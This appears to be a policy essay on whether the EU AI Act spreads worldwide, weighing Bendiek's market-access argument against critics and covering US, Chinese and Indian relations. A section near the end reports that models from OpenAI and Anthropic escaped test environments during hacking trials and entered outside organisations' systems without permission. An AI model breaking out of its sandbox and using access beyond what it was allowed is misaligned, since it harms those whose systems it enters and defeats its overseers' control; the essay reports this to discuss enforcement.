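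The Act is strict on prohibited uses, general-purpose models with systemic risk and the product-safety aspects of high-risk systems. It places few requirements on most other systems, so a company that complies with it may still have to meet additional rules elsewhere. China, for example, has specific rules for recommendation algorithms.

Companies cannot escape the Act by moving abroad, because it also covers systems whose output is used in the EU. They have more influence over how their systems are classified. Under the 2024 text, a provider could decide without an authority's approval that a system on the Act's high-risk list did not pose a high risk, but had to document its reasons. Providers of large general-purpose models have less freedom, since a computing threshold or a Commission decision determines whether the stricter duties apply.

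### A language model and a hospital triage tool

Non-divisibility varies most from product to product. For example, one US company might train a large language model, while another might make software that ranks emergency patients by urgency, a use the AI Act treats as high-risk.

Training a language model takes vast amounts of data and computing power, so a separate European model would be very expensive. If a provider makes its model safer to meet EU requirements, users in other countries will probably get the safer model too. Almada and Radu therefore expect the rules on general-purpose models to spread readily beyond the EU. However, providers can vary access by region much more easily, by releasing a model later in Europe or switching off a feature there without retraining it.

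The company must already adapt the triage tool to each hospital's language, patient records and procedures, so European requirements add one more variation. In *The EU AI Act will have global impact* (Brookings, 2022), Alex Engler considered a similar product, software for assessing job applicants. He expected developers to keep automatic logging everywhere, because it is cheap to reuse, but to spend less on data cleaning, model testing and human oversight outside Europe. A hospital in Houston might therefore get the logs but not the more expensive safeguards.

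The forecasts differ if the tool is part of a medical device. Engler expected manufacturers of regulated products to follow EU rules worldwide, because varying an industrial production process is expensive. Crum argues that companies can easily offer different AI for different markets, even inside cars or medical technology. Crum's view seems more plausible for triage software because a manufacturer can change it without altering the hardware, although each version would need its own tests.

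EU rules could still affect the Houston hospital indirectly. If the triage tool runs on the language model, the tool inherits whatever the model's provider did to comply with the Act.

Engler concluded that the Act would have a global impact but only a limited Brussels effect. He expected the strongest influence on international platforms such as LinkedIn, which cannot easily separate their algorithms by country, and on websites, where a notice that a chatbot is a machine takes almost no effort to add. His forecast predates ChatGPT and covers the Commission's proposal, which did not yet include the chapter on general-purpose models, the part of the Act most likely to spread.

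### Different or delayed products for Europe

In the Meta example, Bendiek and Stürzer describe a choice between complying and leaving. Meyers lists several companies that did something in between:

- Meta offered a paid alternative to targeted advertising in Europe but not elsewhere, and it launched its social network Threads in the EU with a delay.
- Microsoft and Google changed products after EU competition cases but limited the changes to Europe.
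- Apple had decided, when Meyers wrote in January 2025, not to offer its new AI services to EU consumers.

Some companies do apply EU rules worldwide. Apple, for example, is giving up its own iPhone connector everywhere after the EU required a common charger. Meyers suggests that a company's choice depends on how the rule affects users. A company risks its reputation if it gives Europeans a benefit and withholds it from everyone else, but it has no reason to export a rule that annoys customers. In the cases where he names the law behind a separate or delayed product, it is data protection or competition law rather than the AI Act, so these cases only indicate what AI companies could do.

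Separate European versions of products weaken Bendiek's position less than Bradford's. A company that sells one has still accepted the EU's conditions for entering the market, which is what Bendiek and Stürzer mean by setting standards externally, although the protection does not extend beyond the EU. Delayed products are a bigger problem for both positions, because European users go without the product and may press for looser rules.

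### What companies report

Most of this debate is theoretical, but Kullas and colleagues asked 40 companies what they actually do. They ran the study with wvib Schwarzwald AG, a network of family-owned industrial firms in south-western Germany. In their questions, they distinguished rules for products, such as safety and labelling, from rules for production processes, such as environmental and data protection.

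| Share of companies | Product rules | Process rules |
|---|---|---|
| EU rules apply at least partly to their business outside the EU | 72.5% | 57.5% |
| This is an advantage overall | 7.5% | 27.5% |
| Advantages and disadvantages balance | 22.5% | 25% |
| This is a disadvantage overall | 70% | 42.5% |

The study treated AI and cybersecurity requirements as one of four kinds of process rules. Of the companies surveyed, 32.5 per cent said they always or frequently had to follow these requirements when manufacturing outside the EU, the lowest share for any of the four kinds. Another 47.5 per cent said they rarely or never had to, and 20 per cent did not know or gave no answer.

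These figures give only a rough indication for the AI Act. The sample was small, the question combined AI with cybersecurity, and the main high-risk duties did not yet apply. Companies that use AI in their factories also face different choices from those that sell it. Kullas and colleagues consider it too early to judge the Brussels effect for AI.

About 70 per cent of the companies said the EU's influence on technical standards contributed strongly to the global reach of its product rules, while about half said the same of strict regulation. This supports Engler's point that the AI Act leaves much of the detail to European standards bodies, which work closely with their international counterparts. This cooperation may help EU requirements spread more easily, but it also lets foreign companies and governments influence their content.

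The survey also weakens a common argument for the Brussels effect, that European companies gain when competitors abroad face the same rules. This matters to Bendiek because she sees agreement at home as a source of influence. If companies see the spread of EU product rules as a burden, governments may find it harder to defend new rules by pointing to their global reach.

### Weak protection as an export

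Almada and Radu mainly object that the AI Act tries to protect fundamental rights with product safety methods, an objection that would hold even if the Act became a global standard. These methods measure risk by the probability and severity of harm, which works for a faulty machine but less well for many small intrusions that add up to a serious loss of privacy. Providers and private standards bodies also have to translate broad rights into technical requirements, with little public involvement.

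Countries that copied the Act would copy these weaknesses. Companies and users abroad might also assume that a system meeting EU standards respects their rights. Almada and Radu saw a particular danger in the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which was then a draft. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU, and its draft set general principles for all AI systems. They thought the EU was using the negotiations to bring the convention closer to the AI Act.

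The objection applies directly to Bendiek and Stürzer's argument because it concerns the rights they want EU rules to protect. Bendiek could reply that the Act works alongside the GDPR and that other countries are free to add stronger rights. This defence is reasonable, but it means the number of countries adopting EU rules is a poor measure of success.

### Followers, partners and holdouts

Crum, a political scientist in Amsterdam, doubts that the EU will set the global standard. He proposes "experimentalist governance", a theory by Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin in which several jurisdictions face the same uncertain problem, try different rules and learn from one another. He argues that the AI Act suits this model because it leaves many standards open and contains two systems. National authorities mainly supervise high-risk applications, while the Commission supervises general-purpose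 models. Other countries might borrow the bans but would find the whole law hard to copy.

Bendiek can accept much of this. She and Stürzer describe sovereignty as a process, recommend cooperation with companies and other governments, and want to keep details open for negotiation. ECDPM's *Beyond the 'Brussels effect'* similarly argues that the EU will need to work with others as equal partners. But Crum's reading conflicts with the claim that European compromises offer high legal certainty. Compromise in the AI Act also left questions open, and a partner cannot rely on a rule whose content is still undecided.

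Foreign governments appear to have borrowed selectively from the AI Act. In early 2024, Almada and Radu described Brazil's AI bill as relying mostly on individual rights, which go beyond the AI Act's technical requirements. In January 2025, Meyers found that the United States and the United Kingdom were deliberately taking a different approach to AI. A month later, all EU member states and China supported the Paris AI summit's declaration, which covered many of the AI Act's concerns without referring to it. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign.

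Bills can change before they become law and summit declarations are not binding, so these examples don't show how many of the Act's rules other countries had adopted by late 2026. But they provide no evidence that governments were copying the Act as a whole.

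## AI rules in the competition between the United States, China and Europe

The United States and China, home to most of the leading AI companies, can decline to copy the AI Act and can also put pressure on the EU when its rules hinder those companies. Bendiek was studying Europe's position between the two powers before the Commission proposed the Act. This early work deals mainly with China and network security and treats AI mostly as a technology over which states compete.

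### Four scenarios for the EU and China

In 2018 and 2019, Bendiek worked on a scenario analysis with the consultancy Deloitte, Nadine Godehardt and David Schulze of SWP, and Jürgen Neyer of Viadrina University. They asked what conflicts in "digital geopolitics" might look like in 2035, and how the EU, China and non-state actors could help resolve them. They use the term to mean the power politics of states combined with the cross-border networks of companies, platforms and infrastructure.

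In *Beyond hard science*, Bendiek, Godehardt and Schulze (2020) describe how they used a consultancy's language-processing software to search English-language press articles, research papers and patents from about a year. The software displayed some 2,800 to 3,500 texts at a time as points and linked those on overlapping topics, so that related subjects formed dense clusters. The team started with more than 400 "driving factors", trends that could shape future conflicts. It cut the list to about 100 after interviews with Chinese and European experts, and respondents to an online survey rated each factor for influence and uncertainty.

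Around 30 experts from Europe and China then met for a workshop. They grouped the factors into five large uncertainties and chose, by 18 votes to 2, the pair that seemed least dependent on each other. One was whether European and Chinese systems would integrate or fragment, and the other was whether digital networks could withstand attacks. Combining them gave four scenarios:

| | Resilient networks | Vulnerable networks |
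|---|---|---|
| **Integration** | Cyber peace: joint institutions, with competition over whose standards apply | Collapse of digital commons: shared markets, daily cyberattacks and political radicalisation |
| **Fragmentation** | Digital trench warfare: three secure but poorer blocs | Cold War 4.0: failed digital walls and a Europe dependent on US and Chinese suppliers |

*Preventing digital trench warfare between the EU and China* (Bendiek, Godehardt and colleagues, 2019) reports that the experts considered digital trench warfare the most plausible scenario. In it, the United States, China and Europe retreat behind digital barriers, tightly regulate every aspect of technology and fight proxy wars in third countries. To avoid this, the paper recommends giving the cyber dialogue with China more staff and technical expertise.

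The ranking is the judgement of one workshop, not a calculated probability. The software also produced some odd results, such as identifying the "world history of war" as one of the main drivers of future digital conflict, possibly because newspapers were marking the centenary of the First World War. The researchers could not inspect the code, which belonged to the consultancy, and report that the consultancy added many factors from its earlier projects. They found the approach useful for exploring a new field but of limited value as a purely scientific method.

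Rules on AI play only a small part. The experts interviewed named overregulation of technology and an agreement on AI and autonomous weapons as possible factors. But the Cold War 4.0 scenario is relevant to Bendiek's later argument because in it Europe adopts data and security rules that leading companies fail to implement. In 2022 she and Stürzer expected companies to comply because they needed the European market. In the scenario, trade has shrunk to a national, protectionist framework, so access to that market is presumably worth much less.

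### What the "third way" means

In July 2019, Bendiek, Godehardt and Schulze warned in *The Age of Digital Geopolitics & Proxy War Between US and China* that Europe could be crushed between the two superpowers. Its production chains relied on technology from both. The United States had just put Huawei on a sanctions list, while European mobile networks already contained the company's equipment. Italy had joined China's Belt and Road infrastructure initiative on its own. They concluded that Europe could reconcile its interests with China's only if its member states acted together as a Union.

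Bendiek and Martin Schallbruch proposed a "third way" between the American liberal market economy and Chinese authoritarian state capitalism in the SWP Comment *Europe's Third Way in Cyberspace* that December. In the Huawei dispute, they favored letting the company supply equipment under tight controls, provided that every supplier met the same strict certification criteria. Companies would help draft the rules, which would also reflect European values such as data protection.

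The third way puts Europe closer to Washington than to Beijing. Bendiek and Schallbruch count the United States among the liberal democracies, although they see conflicts with it over data protection and competition law. They also warn against protectionism, which could revive the confrontation that Europe wants to avoid.

Bendiek and Schallbruch suggest that the logic of European product standards might one day extend to components of AI. The AI Act follows this pattern by setting the same requirements for recruitment software from a Texan supplier as from a Chinese one. But they also point out that technology cannot remove doubts about whether a manufacturer is trustworthy, and that the EU has to assess this politically. A Chinese hiring tool could meet every high-risk requirement and still leave European governments worried about Beijing's influence over its maker.

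### The advice for talks with Washington

By March 2022 Bendiek was looking mainly to the United States for cooperation. In their SWP Comment of that month, she and Stürzer write that the path ahead "can only be international, and especially transatlantic". They argue that European users and American companies depend on each other, and that both sides of the Atlantic, as liberal democracies, share a commitment to privacy, free speech and fair competition at a time when autocracies are on the rise.

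The Trade and Technology Council (TTC) was meant to turn this common ground into policy. It had ten working groups. Bendiek and Stürzer say the one on AI grew out of the debate over the AI Act and was supposed to make the act's "rather broad" legal language more specific. They conclude that the EU should keep using the Brussels effect and hold to its framework, while leaving room to negotiate the details with partners and companies. They also suggest admitting Canada to the council.

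In the Comment, Bendiek and Stürzer also warn that the EU's new digital rules apply primarily to foreign companies, especially American and Asian ones, "which can lead to disputes". They cite American concerns that the Digital Markets Act singled out US companies as an example. They recommend involving companies and American partners in working out the specifics, but do not discuss what the EU should do if Washington rejects the framework itself.

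Through the council, the two sides published a joint roadmap on trustworthy AI and risk management in December 2022, and in 2023 they added a list of 65 AI terms with shared definitions. A common vocabulary makes it easier to write compatible standards, so this was a modest success for the idea of negotiating details. But the documents were not binding, and EU institutions and European standards bodies still had to settle what the AI Act's broad terms require.

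The council's sixth meeting, in Leuven in April 2024, was the last before Donald Trump returned to the presidency. Bendiek and Stürzer had reported that the Commission first proposed the council in 2020, during Trump's first term, and got little response until Joe Biden took office. The council therefore depended heavily on who governed in Washington. Bendiek and Stürzer understate this risk by emphasizing shared values.

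### American objections since 2025

At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance warned Europe against "excessive regulation" of AI, as Csernatoni (2025) recounts in *The EU's AI Power Play*. In a joint statement on trade that August, the EU and the United States promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". Days later, President Trump threatened to impose tariffs on countries with digital taxes or rules for digital services and markets, and to restrict exports of American chips to them. In December 2025 the US Trade Representative's office threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies, naming SAP and the French AI developer Mistral among those that benefited from access to the American market.

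Vance spoke directly about AI, whereas the later threats mainly concerned taxes and platform rules. Those threats still affect Bendiek's premises, because her argument covers EU digital regulation as a whole. The United States and Europe still depend on each other, but the US government showed that it could use Europe's dependence against it. It also reversed Bendiek and Stürzer's mechanism by making access to the American market conditional on changes in European policy. Once a government intervenes on a company's behalf, the EU has to consider losses for exporters outside the AI sector as well as whether the company would leave.

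The premise of shared values has held up less well. Bendiek and Stürzer listed free speech among those values, but American officials now describe European platform rules as censorship. Bendiek and Stürzer correctly warned of disputes, although they expected ones that negotiators could settle within the EU's framework.

In July 2023 the EU adopted a new framework for data transfers to the United States, as Bendiek and Stürzer had urged. The Digital Omnibus, however, postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties, which is hard to reconcile with the advice to hold to the rules. These decisions show only whether the EU followed the advice, not whether the advice was right. The delay also doesn't prove that the EU gave in to American pressure, since legislators gave other reasons for it.

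The EU would need more than good arguments in a working group to keep its rules under threat of tariffs. It has an "anti-coercion instrument" for defending itself against economic pressure from other countries. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung described the instrument as a serious effort to make the EU a credible global actor, but the EU had not yet used it at the time.

### The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

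The EU may soon have to decide how firmly to apply the AI Act to American companies. According to *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (2026), a report by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026 that their models had broken out of test environments during trials of their hacking skills. The models had reached the public internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission.

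In October the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. Euronews first reported this in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that formal investigations could begin in December and lead to fines of up to 3 per cent of yearly sales. She names Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as one of four companies that the agents hacked. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies.

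Both companies answered the Commission, which fits Bendiek and Stürzer's expectation that American firms will cooperate to keep their European business. But answering questions takes little effort. A heavy fine, or an order to restrict a model in Europe, would test the claim properly, because European customers would also lose something and Washington might retaliate.

It is also unclear whether the Act covers what happened. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute the Act's reach, some because of its research exemption. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The companies had planned closed tests, but the models ended up in real systems.

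Whether the exemption applies matters more to Bendiek's reading of the Act than the size of any fine. If it does, the EU can set conditions for the models a Californian company sells in Europe but has little control over what the company does in its laboratory before they go on sale. A company could then meet every condition of market access and still cause harm in Europe with a model it had never offered there.

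### India as another partner

In April 2026 Bendiek and Tobias Scholz published their chapter on the EU and India in *The Return of Power Politics to the Market* (Hilpert, Lohmann and colleagues, 2026). They argue that cooperation could help the EU and India respond to the rivalry between the United States and China "without having to choose sides". In the chapter, the United States appears largely as one of two powers on which Europe should depend less, whereas the 2022 Comment presented it as Europe's indispensable partner in democratic technology.

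This suggests that Bendiek now looks further afield, but the chapter's topic explains part of the difference. Her view of market access has hardly changed. She and Scholz write that global companies will have to align their AI products with EU standards to reach 450 million potential consumers. They see the EU as "exporting" a vision of ethical AI based on transparency, non-discrimination and human oversight, through companies and through talks in the United Nations, the OECD and the Council of Europe.

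They are more cautious about Europe's AI industry. Only a few language models have become established in the European market, and one of their two examples, Llama, comes from the American company Meta. They mention the criticism that regulation holds back innovation, and the counterargument that specialised rules could help European companies lead in areas such as health and environmental technology. The EU has responded with a "dual strategy" of promoting AI development while setting clear rules.

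India cannot easily fill the gap. Bendiek and Scholz put its investment in AI research and development at about one billion dollars, compared with the 137 billion that China claims to have invested. No Indian company has built a language model that can compete with ChatGPT or China's DeepSeek. India has also passed few digital laws and tends to intervene for national security reasons, as when it banned more than 200 Chinese apps after border clashes in 2020. It is therefore an unlikely ally for spreading rules like the AI Act's.

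In 2023 the EU and India set up a Trade and Technology Council, separate from the transatlantic one. Bendiek and Scholz list joint projects from it on digital infrastructure, electronic signatures, chip design and telecommunications, but none on AI. The Jacques Delors Centre's *From Strategy to Implementation. Building an EU–India AI Partnership* (2026) likewise finds that cooperation on AI remains largely an intention, and proposes practical work on computing power, data and language technologies. SWP's *India as an Ambivalent Partner in Global Digital Policy* (2022) had already pointed to profound differences over data protection and the powers of security authorities.

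The EU as a whole has also moved beyond exporting rules. Bômont and von der Brelie (2026), in *Autonomy through partnerships*, examined 199 EU-led digital initiatives around the world and found that they now include infrastructure, research and cybersecurity. These projects give the EU something to offer partners that do not want its regulations.

### Credibility or capacity

Csernatoni, a researcher at Carnegie Europe, argues that deregulation at home weakens the EU's credibility as a guardian of digital rights and its bargaining power in talks on global AI governance. Her main example is the proposed AI liability directive, which the Commission dropped in 2025. It would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to claim compensation by no longer requiring them to prove every step by which a system caused the damage.

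Bendiek also links influence abroad to firm commitments at home, but her focus on market access leads to a different view of this example. The liability directive concerned compensation after harm had occurred, so dropping it did not change the conditions for entering the market. The later delay of the high-risk duties affected those conditions directly and is a better example of the danger Csernatoni describes. Her claim about credibility is still a prediction, since she names no government that has paid less attention to the EU because of its deregulation.

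Others think that Europe's real problem is a lack of capacity. In *Europe's Digital Sovereignty*, Hobbs (2020) argued that the EU could not keep relying on its regulatory power and risked becoming a battleground for the United States and China. In his 2024 report on European competitiveness, which Csernatoni discusses, Mario Draghi blames inconsistent and restrictive regulation as well as weak investment. According to the report, 73 per cent of foundational AI models since 2017 have come from the United States and 15 per cent from China. In 2023 the EU attracted 8 billion dollars in venture capital for AI, compared with 68 billion in the United States.

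Csernatoni accepts that Europe needs far more investment but disputes that looser rules would bring it. She considers fragmented markets, cautious investors and dependence on foreign cloud providers greater obstacles. She concedes that Europe's reputation for strict rules deters founders and investors, whether or not it is deserved.

Bendiek has never treated rules as sufficient. In 2019 she and Schallbruch wrote that "crash barriers alone do not produce roadworthy vehicles" and called for investment and innovation policy. They argued that Europe does not have to lead in technology before it sets high standards, citing the GDPR as evidence that the EU can set its own rules and that consumers value quality. They said less about the objection that the United States and China will dominate as long as their products perform better.

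That objection is stronger for AI. The GDPR mostly required companies to change how they handled data, and European customers could usually keep the same service, so it is weak evidence on whether a hospital or an engineering firm would accept a less capable model to get stricter rules. Bendiek and Scholz assume in their 2026 chapter that users prefer AI they can trust, but they give no evidence of how much performance users would give up for it.
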